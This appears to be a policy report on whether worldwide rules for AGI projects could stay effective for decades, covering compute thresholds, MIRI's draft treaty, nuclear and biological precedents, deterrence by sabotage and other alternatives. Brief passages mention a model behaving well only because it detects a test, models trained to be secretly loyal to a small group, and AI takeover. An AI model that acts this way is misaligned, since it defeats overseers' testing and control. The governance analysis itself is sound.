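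Developers could also spread a training run across many small groups of chips. In late 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The model had 10 billion parameters and learned from 1 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or about a seventeenth of the draft treaty's limit. Later distributed training runs have probably used more compute.

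The chips were in groups of eight, each below the treaty's sixteen-chip limit. Connecting the groups to train one model would still have broken the treaty, because it counts chips that work together as one cluster. But an inspector who visited any single group would have found a legal number of chips.

Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the number of chips they can contain, or asking internet providers to look for patterns of data transfer that suggest a training run. A competent group might disguise those patterns. A lower chip limit would require more universities and businesses to accept inspections.

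### Weights that nobody can recall

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many people have copies of those with open weights. The draft treaty treats these copies as unrecoverable and instead forbids anyone to give an existing model more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. That would stop large improvements but not small alterations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used for pretraining. For a model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 1 per cent is 4 × 10²², which the treaty would allow with approval and monitoring.

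A company can't prove to a rival government that it has deleted a model, even if it has. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, so a copy fits on a portable drive. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. If somebody built a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would have to watch every small cluster that could run it.

Barnett sorts possible setbacks by how easily governments could reverse them. A state that refuses inspections can change its mind, and engineers can repair a compromised monitoring system. It would be difficult to recover widely scattered chips, and almost impossible to make people forget a better algorithm or to withdraw a dangerous model after its release. This is a good argument for controlling chips before governments agree that a halt is necessary, because waiting could make a halt impossible.

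### Keeping a threshold up to date

The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold on a schedule. If a law divided a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP by three every year, it would fall to about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP after ten years. A single H100 could do that much training in half a day. If chips keep getting cheaper at the current rate, a chip as fast as an H100 would cost a little over $2,000 by then, so governments would have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

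A fixed schedule would also be wrong if progress sped up or slowed down. Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it, so either government could block a lasting change.

Regulators could forbid a capability instead of an amount of compute, and such a rule would not weaken as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training this way, but nobody can test a model before it exists, and by then somebody might have copied the weights. They would instead test models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP for signs that smaller models were becoming dangerous, and use the results to adjust the compute limits.

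These tests would also have to account for inference compute. None of the existing threshold rules compared in *Beyond Training* (2026) does so.

A third remedy is to track chips more thoroughly. The draft treaty would give states 120 days to declare every cluster above the sixteen-chip limit and require them to update the list at least every 90 days. They would have to report chips before moving them and let inspectors watch the destruction of broken ones. The treaty could also limit how many new chips the world makes each year, so that no state could stockpile chips and then withdraw.

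Scher and colleagues think a group of 100,000 chips is easy to find and 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a job that takes 10,000 chips today will take 100 in about four years. Inspectors would have to improve very quickly just to stay as effective as they are now.

### Restricting research

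All these remedies try to keep up with better algorithms. MIRI's draft also tries to stop people from inventing them. It would restrict four kinds of research:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they greatly increase its capabilities or reduce the compute it needs
- ways to train models outside monitored facilities
- better methods for making AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

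Research on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it didn't advance general abilities. The treaty's technical body would decide which restricted research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Member states could not fund, teach or publish the banned research. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10²² FLOP would have to use methods from an approved list.

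To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in organisations that might break the rules. They would also keep track of where people with relevant experience worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, while about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Two large governments could feasibly watch 5,000 people, but not everyone who might have a good idea.

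Scher lists 28 methods that could help governments verify or support such restrictions. For example, an AI could search a company's code for banned techniques and report only the violations, which would protect trade secrets. Governments could run sting operations or pay whistleblowers. America's financial regulator already gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

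Most people obey the law, and investors avoid illegal businesses. Scher guesses that a credible ban would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, though he calls this speculative. If efficiency gains slowed in proportion, a cut to 10 per cent would stretch the 4.2 years in the first example to 42 years. That is probably too optimistic, because the researchers who continued might be unusually talented or determined, and AI systems could do much of the work of the people who stopped.

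AI that can do research is a serious problem for the whole approach. Governments can interview a few thousand experts, but not every copy of a program. Scher notes that closely monitoring an AI raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person. Even so, inspectors would first have to find the computer it was running on.

Many people would object to policing research even if it worked. A government that tracks scientists' jobs and reads their code could use the same powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a race to superintelligence could give a handful of people far more power than inspectors would have. This argument is persuasive only to people who think that superintelligence is possible and that the restrictions would prevent it. If the restrictions instead drove the work into secret military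 laboratories, the public would lose both freedom and safety.

Secrecy also faces legal obstacles. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thought of it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates the right to free speech. In 1979, the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

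Encryption is a discouraging precedent. The United States classified strong encryption as a weapon and controlled its export until 1996, but programmers had already spread it around the world. Better training methods can spread the same way, as a few pages of text or code.

The ban could also slow the research needed to lift it safely. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train AI from human feedback partly to make AI follow people's wishes. The same method helped make chatbots commercially successful. An official classifying it in advance could reasonably have called it either safety research or capabilities research.

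A narrow ban would still be useful if it reduced the number of people working on better algorithms, especially people with access to large computers. But it probably could not stop a small, secret team.

### What the nuclear treaty has and hasn't prevented

Institutional decay is easiest to study in agreements that have lasted for decades. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. It recognises five of them as nuclear powers, while the others accept international inspections and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

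In 1963, President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably part of the reason, along with American security guarantees and the difficulty of making a bomb. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons, although Israel has never confirmed this. Similarly partial coverage of AGI projects might be a disaster if one project outside the rules is enough to cause a catastrophe.

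Iraq did join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited the nuclear sites it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that it had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly at a research centre they had been inspecting. They had mostly been checking materials that Iraq told them about. In 1997, the International Atomic Energy Agency approved stronger terms that help inspectors look for undeclared activities, but each state has to accept them separately.

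An AI treaty would need similar powers from the start. MIRI's draft lets inspectors visit a suspected site on 24 hours' notice, up to twenty times a year in each country. But the Executive Council must approve each visit by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Each could still use its intelligence agencies to watch the other.

Nuclear inspectors can use the same threshold for decades, but AI inspectors probably couldn't. The International Atomic Energy Agency has long used 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, and the amount a simple bomb needs doesn't shrink much from year to year. The computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls about threefold every year, so an equivalent figure for AI could be out of date before the treaty took effect.

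The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was originally due to last 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, without a vote, in return for promises that included progress on nuclear disarmament. This removed the risk that the treaty would expire during a future crisis. It also left the states without nuclear weapons with less leverage over the five that had them, and many of those states complain that disarmament has been far too slow. A treaty that let the leading AI countries keep their best models while everyone else stayed behind could cause similar resentment.

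North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The treaty lets a state leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The United Nations imposed sanctions after the test, but North Korea kept its weapons.

The draft AI treaty would also last indefinitely and let a state leave for the same reason, but with twelve months' notice. During that year, the departing state would have to hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, or let inspectors make them unusable. Other countries could still take action against it if it then tried to build superintelligence. The aim is to prevent a state from using its membership to acquire chips and then leaving with them.

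These terms are much stronger than the NPT's, but a government determined to build superintelligence might ignore them. Scher and colleagues suggest the more reliable option of installing switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. Another option is to make chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing the chips' licences. Either method would make leaving much less attractive. But armed forces would be reluctant to depend on computers that a rival could turn off, and hackers might manage to use the switches.

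### What the Soviet biological programme shows about secrecy

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and had no inspectors. The Soviet Union was one of its leading members, but at about the same time it greatly expanded a secret biological weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

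Western governments began to understand the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. Countries then negotiated over inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the proposed text, and the convention still has no inspectors.

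The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that a large illegal AI project could stay secret for years, because the state kept tens of thousands of people mostly silent for well over a decade. MIRI's draft tries to encourage informants by offering asylum to them and their families, which the Biological Weapons Convention doesn't do. That offer might have led Pasechnik to defect sooner, but it wouldn't have helped anyone whom the security services never allowed to travel.

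AI resembles both nuclear and biological weapons. A very large data centre is like a uranium enrichment plant, since it is expensive and hard to hide. Research on algorithms is more like biology, since a small group can do it with ordinary equipment that has many legitimate uses. As algorithms improve, training a dangerous system will take fewer chips, and AI projects will become more like biological laboratories.

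### The chip rule that lasted four months

The US AI Diffusion Rule shows how quickly a national rule can disappear. The Commerce Department issued it in January 2025, in the last week of President Biden's term. It let eighteen close allies buy advanced chips almost freely, kept strict limits on countries such as China, and capped the computing power that most other countries could import. It also controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models.

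Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries. NVIDIA, which wanted to sell more chips abroad, had campaigned against it.

The rule was easy to undo because one administration had made it alone, shortly before leaving office. Congress had not voted for it, and no foreign government had promised anything in return, so the next administration lost little by repealing it. A later government could bring back a similar rule, but it could not recover the chips that companies had sold abroad in the meantime.

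A law passed by Congress would have been harder to repeal, but slower to update. A treaty gives a government another reason to keep a rule, because leaving would release its rivals from their promises too. But a government may still leave. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban intermediate-range missiles indefinitely, but the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. International rules are more durable than a company's pledge, which the company can drop without asking anyone, but they still need governments that want to keep them.

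### How long the rules would have to last

A ban on training more powerful AI might be temporary, but some rules would probably have to continue after it ended. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose a worldwide halt until researchers have justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. They think this could take decades. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but don't think anyone can count on it being enough. Governments would also need time to prepare for mass unemployment and to prevent a small group from seizing power.

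AI might shorten the wait by doing safety research itself. Scher and colleagues doubt this because the first AGIs may not be able to solve such difficult problems quickly. More capable systems would have a better chance but would be more dangerous to build. Their reasons are plausible, but they don't show that a careful attempt would fail.

If someone found a way to make AI safe, some rules would still be needed to make sure every project used it. MIRI's plan therefore keeps some international coordination even after superintelligence arrives. The rules could be light if safe methods became cheap and worked better than unsafe ones, because developers would adopt them anyway. But enforcement might have to be permanent if safe methods stayed slower or more expensive, since somebody would always have a reason to avoid them.

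The arithmetic of repeated risk also shows why holding the danger at a low level is not a permanent solution. If r₁ is the chance of catastrophe in the first year, r₂ in the second and so on, the chance of at least one catastrophe in T years is

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − r_T).

Suppose the world's total risk stays at 0.1 per cent a year. The cumulative risk is 9.5 per cent after a century and 63 per cent after a thousand years, and it keeps rising towards certainty. Now suppose the yearly risk starts ten times higher, at 1 per cent, but falls by a tenth every year. The cumulative risk then never reaches 10 per cent, however long people wait. (The yearly risk also has to fall fast enough. If it were 1 per cent divided by the number of the year, it would fall for ever, but the cumulative risk would still creep very slowly towards certainty.)

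The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of fifteen projects, where a rule held each one's risk to 0.1 per cent a year. Their combined risk was 14 per cent over ten years but would be 53 per cent over fifty.

Technical decay makes this worse, because the yearly risk rises as the rule covers fewer dangerous projects. If the yearly risk starts at 0.1 per cent and grows by a fifth each year, the total risk over twenty years is about 17 per cent, compared with 2 per cent if the yearly risk stays constant. Rules can give researchers time to find safer methods and governments time to build better defences. If neither happens, a rule that works well in its first decade can fail over a century.

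### Who would decide that the danger has passed

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers should have a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, and there should be broad agreement that their methods would work on superintelligence. There should also be strong controls against misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to develop the technology carefully. The draft does not specify how to measure these conditions.

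The treaty would let the United States and China end the restrictions by agreeing to amend it. Other members could attend a review conference every three years and make recommendations, but they would have no vote. If the two powers decided that they would both benefit from superintelligence, they could accept a risk on behalf of everyone else. But the weaker of the two might keep the ban in place because it expected to lose any race that followed.

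Giving the decision to scientists would help only partly. Many of the people who best understand advanced AI have worked for companies that would make money if the ban ended, and the treaty's staff could lose their jobs if it did. Governments could ask several independent groups to examine the evidence and publish their disagreements, then require a large majority of member states to approve any change. That would give smaller countries a real vote, though the United States and China might refuse to join on those terms.

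Even honest experts could not test a superintelligence before somebody built one. A cautious approach would be to raise the training limit in steps. Developers might train models with ten times more compute, then stop for a year or more while outsiders tested them. If the safety methods began to fail, the experts might notice while the models were still weak enough to control. This would work less well if dangerous abilities appeared suddenly, or if a model behaved well only because it detected a test. Each step would also give a better starting model to a state that planned to cheat.

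Governments might also end the rules because they no longer trusted them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. A false suspicion could lead them to the same decision as a real violation, so inspectors would need to show honest governments that their rivals were also complying.

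## Alternatives to universal rules, and the costs of universal rules

Rules for every AGI project would be hard to agree on and even harder to keep effective for decades, so some researchers look for alternatives. A single project might get so far ahead that it could stop or absorb the others, or many AI systems might police one another. States might deter dangerous projects by threatening to sabotage them. Safety measures might become so easy to adopt that every developer used them, or society might prepare well enough to cope with whatever careless developers release.

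### One project that gets ahead of the rest

In the group of solutions that Turchin and colleagues call "One AI", the first very capable AI prevents anyone from building a dangerous second one. It might use force, outcompete its rivals, or negotiate so well that governments accept its terms. Ben Goertzel has suggested a limited version, an "AI Nanny" somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would keep order while humans worked out how to build something better. Critics replied that making the nanny safe would mean solving almost every problem that makes superintelligence dangerous.

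This approach would work best for a project with a lead of several years, which would have time to spend on safety. Turchin and colleagues also suspect that the first big effort would be the most careful. The Manhattan Project's scientists checked whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, while the Soviet Union later exploded a bomb over its own troops. But this comparison makes the Americans look more careful than they were, because they also sent soldiers close to nuclear tests in the 1950s.

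A dominant AI could enforce safety requirements on every project in the world for as long as it stayed dominant, but rivals might attack before it was ready. Using an American AI to shut down Chinese laboratories, for example, might be an act of war, and a government that expected this might strike first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls it "trampling" when a state uses a decisive AI advantage to undermine another country's survival. Governments might act on the fear of trampling even if nobody knew whether such an advantage was technically possible.

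Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines a more modest plan that would merge Western AGI development into one project and leave China outside. Western companies would mostly stop racing each other. Pooling their chips might also lengthen the lead over China, which would leave more time to pause before superintelligence. But China might merge its own projects in response, bureaucracy might slow the Western project, and politicians who had created it to beat China would find it hard to pause.

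The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would probably have fewer systems to defend and more government help, but its weights would be a more valuable target. Forethought therefore thinks merging projects is more likely to stop less capable thieves from stealing the weights than to stop China.

Forethought tentatively concludes that merging AGI projects into one is probably harmful on balance, mainly because it would concentrate power. When several companies compete, each has experts who can expose another's misconduct, and each has to sell its best systems to keep up. A single project could keep its best systems for itself. Somebody might also train them to be secretly loyal to a small group, and few outsiders would have the skill to notice. The government could let other companies sell versions of the project's models, or ban the project from lobbying politicians, but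 it could also withdraw these protections later. Forethought also asks what would stop the project from ignoring them once it had enormous power.

Forethought calls its analysis a rough research note and says nobody should be very confident that merging would be good. The case for merging Western companies depends a lot on whether regulation could stop them from racing, and is stronger if it couldn't.

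*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes what an American government project would need, without taking a position on whether to merge AGI projects. A board with legal powers from Congress would approve or refuse each new model, technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, and a separate team would develop ways to verify an international agreement. The project would also need a plan for using its lead without violence and without ending its rivals' sovereignty. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that this "may prove impossible", in which case the project should prioritize diplomacy. A national project might therefore still need a treaty.

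### AI systems that police one another

Turchin and colleagues also describe a "net of AIs", in which many projects would keep running and their AIs would restrain any AI that became dangerous. Together, the AIs would be more intelligent than a single rogue AI. They would also have different goals, so a mistake in one AI's goals would be less likely to decide everyone's future.

Under one alternative to universal rules, laboratories would share all their data and results with each other. Laboratories that didn't take part would fall behind, and one that suddenly stopped sharing would look suspicious. In 1942, for example, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb after noticing that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. But if laboratories published their results, dangerous projects could use them too.

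Even if safe AIs could contain an unsafe one, the balance between them would have to last. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd suggests that a handful of governments might keep superintelligent AIs in balance for a while, as nine states have so far done with nuclear weapons. He doubts the balance would last indefinitely, because more people would get such AIs and the least scrupulous would probably attack first. One commenter objected that if a first attack can defeat everyone, a responsible group could use the same power to stop AGI from spreading. Herd agreed, but thought responsible people would hesitate longer.

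The AIs would also need to see what every project was doing. Herd suggests, as one option, universal surveillance by a loose coalition of AGIs, perhaps with encryption to protect people's privacy if anyone can make that work. This would be universal enforcement with AGIs as the inspectors, and somebody would still have to decide what they should look for.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that governments deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War, in which each side's ability to retaliate made a nuclear attack suicidal. They think powerful states would threaten sabotage anyway, and that clear warnings and gradual escalation would make this less dangerous.

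*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows how far AGI differs from nuclear weapons. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if

πV − (1 − π)D − I > 0,

where V is the value of winning, π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the initial cost. Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. If π is 0.1, V has to be more than 910 to justify an attack, but if π is 0.9, it only has to be more than about 12. A credible threat of retaliation therefore makes waiting much more attractive. In the AGI race, the loser can't retaliate against a winner that controls its AI. If the winner loses control, the state that held back suffers the same disaster.

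Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that, under their plan, a state would disrupt a dangerous project before it succeeded, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. The plan doesn't depend on retaliation.

To do this, a state would have to know how close its rival was. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest acting when a huge fleet of AIs begins to design the next generation without human help. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), companies will automate research gradually, so no single step will clearly cross that line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that reliable observation is harder than the plan assumes. Inspections would help, but MIRI points out that the argument is circular, because a state would have to make a credible threat to obtain inspections and would need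 the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the step from automated research to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. Some of their critics think it could take only days, in which case the warning would come too late.

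Another problem is that sabotage may only delay a project. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's analyst describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's work, but neither stopped. A state might therefore decide that racing is worth the risk. Suppose success is worth V to it, rivals stop its project with probability d, and the sabotage leaves it K worse off than if it had stopped voluntarily. Racing is worth (1 − d)V − dK, while stopping is worth zero. If K is zero, racing is better whenever it has any chance of success. If d is 0.9, K has to be more than a ninth of V to deter the state.

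Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state that stops is essentially as badly off as one that is sabotaged, since it loses its project either way. On that view, K is close to zero. Rivals could raise K by threatening targets outside the AI project, but MIRI warns that this would make a wider war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence would be useful even against a state that kept racing, because the state might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack and would have to spend money on protection instead of research.

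Wildeford adds in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it may be hard to tell who carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think this matters less than it would for nuclear retaliation, because a state may fear losing its project whoever is responsible. Barnett and Scher identify a more awkward condition, that laboratories need enough security to keep out terrorists but not enough to stop rival governments from observing and disrupting them.

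Even supporters of this arrangement don't expect it to last. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold "for some years", until states can move to a system they can verify. They think the threat of sabotage gives governments a reason to accept inspections. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at chip factories and large data centres. A line there would be easier to monitor, but it would resemble a treaty limit backed by threats.

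### Safety cheap enough for everyone

The alignment tax is the extra money or time a developer spends, or the performance it gives up, to make an AI safe. If the tax fell to zero, governments wouldn't have to find every project or maintain a treaty, and a project that began in 2050 would probably use the safe method because it was standard.

Even a small burden from safety requirements could put some developers off. On a year-long project, a 5 per cent delay is about 18 days. A company without close rivals would hardly notice, but it could decide a race between two laboratories a fortnight apart. Customers might also prefer a less restricted product. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) observe in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that some developers leave out safeguards because safeguards can reduce a product's quality. Mistral, for example, released some model weights without safeguards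 so that users could test and refine their own.

If one careless project could cause a catastrophe, nearly every project has to adopt the safe method. If fifteen projects decide independently, each must be 99.7 per cent likely to adopt it for there to be a 95 per cent chance that they all do. With 150 projects, each must be 99.97 per cent likely.

Turchin and colleagues suggest undercutting dangerous projects with cheap, safe AI that could do almost anything a customer wanted but couldn't improve itself. Most companies would then have little reason to build their own AGI. But an army that wanted an advantage over its enemies would still have a reason to build one, and so would a scientist who wanted to be first.

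Researchers don't know how large the alignment tax will be for AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic as saying that developing safe advanced AI could be anywhere from "very easy to impossible". Research that lowers the tax is worthwhile however large the tax turns out to be, because a lower tax would also make any universal rule easier to enforce.

### Preparing for capabilities that will spread

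Society can also adapt to AI by trying to reduce the harm it causes once the technology has spread. Bernardi and colleagues trace the path to harm through development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact. Limits on AGI projects affect development and diffusion, while adaptation affects the later stages. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords. The company can make it harder to find out who works there, train its staff to recognise the emails, and limit the damage after a theft.

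Bernardi and colleagues recommend adaptation partly because dangerous capabilities get cheaper to develop. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, makes a related proposal in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). She wants governments to prepare during the "adaptation buffer", the time between a leading laboratory first developing a capability and that capability becoming widely available. If it took two years to set up screening for orders of synthetic DNA and the buffer lasted six months, roughly how far open-weight models have recently lagged behind the leading ones, governments would have to start eighteen months before any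 AI could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. If leading laboratories had to report new capabilities, governments would know when the buffer had begun.

One country can adapt without waiting for the others, and its defences don't depend on who built the AI. Adapting may also give the country an advantage. RAND lists managing large-scale AI risk as one of five races between countries, because the value of AI depends partly on how much harm it causes.

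Adaptation can still fail against attacks that are much easier to carry out than to stop. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about defence-first strategies because biological weapons seem to allow such attacks. Adaptation also can't remedy human extinction, so it would have to stop an AI takeover before it succeeded.

The table compares how far each alternative could reach and how long it could last.

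| Alternative | Projects it could reach | How long it could last | Does it need worldwide enforcement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant project | All, if it defeats or absorbs its rivals | While it stays dominant | Yes, by the dominant project |
| AIs that police one another | Those that the AIs can observe | Until the balance breaks down | Yes, by the AIs |
| Threats of sabotage | Those that rivals can find and disrupt | A few years, according to its supporters | Yes, by powerful states |
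| Cheap safety | All whose owners want safe AI | While safe methods stay competitive | No |
| Adaptation | All, but only for harms that defenders can handle | While defences keep up | No |

A dominant project or a group of states that threatened sabotage could enforce limits without the consent of the affected countries. Under a treaty, those countries would at least have a chance to negotiate the terms.

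### Surveillance and abuse of power

Universal rules have serious drawbacks even if they work, including the surveillance they might require. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a "black ball" would be a technology that destroys civilisation by default, such as a nuclear bomb that anyone could make at home. Bostrom argues that civilisation would probably need far more effective policing and global governance to survive one.

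He illustrates this with a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. He estimates that, at about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He presents this as a possibility to consider, and acknowledges how badly a government could misuse it.

Some people worry more about a world government than about the risks it would be meant to prevent. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a totalitarian world government might last much longer than past dictatorships, because its people would have no freer countries to compare it with. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that a single world government could make a fatal choice for everybody at once. These concerns apply to AI rules too, because Turchin and colleagues think that a United Nations agency able to stop dangerous AI would need the power to use force and would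 in practice be a world government for AI.

However, inspectors could begin enforcing a rule for AGI projects by watching data centres, and leave most people alone until dangerous training became cheap. The objection about mass surveillance therefore becomes stronger the longer the rules have to last.

An authority that can only stop large training runs is also less dangerous than one that owns a superintelligence. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a harmful permanent regime as high under an American national project, but medium under both continued light regulation and the worldwide halt they prefer. These ratings are their own judgements, but they show that even supporters of a halt think somebody could abuse it. Divided control would reduce this risk, though two governments that jointly controlled an agency could still use it against everyone else.

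In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask supporters of exceptional measures where they would stop, and whether governments would ban open weights, require approval for every new model, or restrict where researchers can move. A treaty could list the powers inspectors don't have, and make the more intrusive ones they do have expire unless governments renewed them. But a power that can expire gives less protection over several decades.

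### Small developers, late arrivals and lost benefits

Strict rules could also favour leading companies, which can afford auditors and lawyers when a small competitor might not be able to. Bernardi and colleagues warn that a limit on a fixed level of capability would apply to ever smaller organisations as costs fell, and perhaps eventually to individual citizens. Lighter duties for small developers would help, but wouldn't solve the problem of a small developer that wanted to publish the weights of a dangerous model.

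A ban on publishing those weights would deprive people of independent research, lower prices and an alternative to a few large companies. Governments could reduce the loss by banning publication only of models that fail specific safety tests and by giving outside researchers access to closed models. They would probably still block some useful models by mistake. Those mistakes are easier to justify if publication would risk a global disaster than if it would help a few more people commit fraud.

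Universal limits could also be unfair to countries that have not yet built powerful AI. If governments froze training at today's level, the United States and China would keep their models, chips and experts, while Nigeria and Brazil would lose the chance to catch up. The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries extra time to comply, but doing the same for AI would defeat the purpose of the limits if one AGI project could cause a catastrophe.

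Fairness would have to come from other benefits, such as cheap access to approved AI, a share of its profits and a vote on when to lift the limits. Countries without AGI projects also have their own reason to accept limits, because they could suffer from an accident in someone else's laboratory or have to obey whoever won the race. But this would convince few of them if the leading countries kept building more powerful AI.

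Delay could also lead to more deaths. About 60 million people die each year, many of them from diseases that advanced AI might help to cure. If AGI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it for a year would result in 6 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If AGI would prevent every death, the reduction would need to be more than 0.75 percentage points.

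This calculation counts only people alive today and treats a postponed death as a life saved. Counting future generations would make delay look much better. Delay would look worse if the extra year didn't make AI safer, or if people spent it secretly building more dangerous systems. Exempting specialised medical AI would preserve some of the benefits during the delay.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Insurers can predict car accidents from records of many past ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but there are no such records or rules for an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore choose policies that help under many different assumptions and avoid restricting freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

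Nobody has a reliable probability of extinction from AGI, so delaying development and allowing it to continue are both bets on an unknown risk. Which bet a person should prefer depends on how much they think a delay would reduce that risk. Someone who thinks a year's delay would reduce it by a percentage point should probably accept the delay, while someone who thinks it would make no difference should not.

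### Whether limits make society more fragile

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that limits on who can obtain powerful AI would be impossible to enforce and would make society more fragile. The knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, and falling costs would push governments towards increasingly harsh controls. If most people relied on a few approved models, one flaw could affect them all, just as computer worms in the 2000s spread among machines running Windows. Fewer researchers would be able to study those models and find their flaws. Governments might also neglect other defences, so a single leak could do much more damage.

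Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen society against attacks from any source. In their later essay, they note that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years and that anyone can download them. Defenders used these tools to make software safer. This precedent is more encouraging for computer security, where a company can repair a flaw and quickly send the repair to its customers, than for biology, where developing a vaccine and giving it to billions of people takes much longer.

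Governments' ability to enforce limits depends largely on how long they keep their leverage over chips. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* agrees that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, but calls computing power the closest thing. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions could gain a few months at most, though they accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. Those months could help a government finish a defence that was nearly ready, but would be of almost no use to one that had done nothing.

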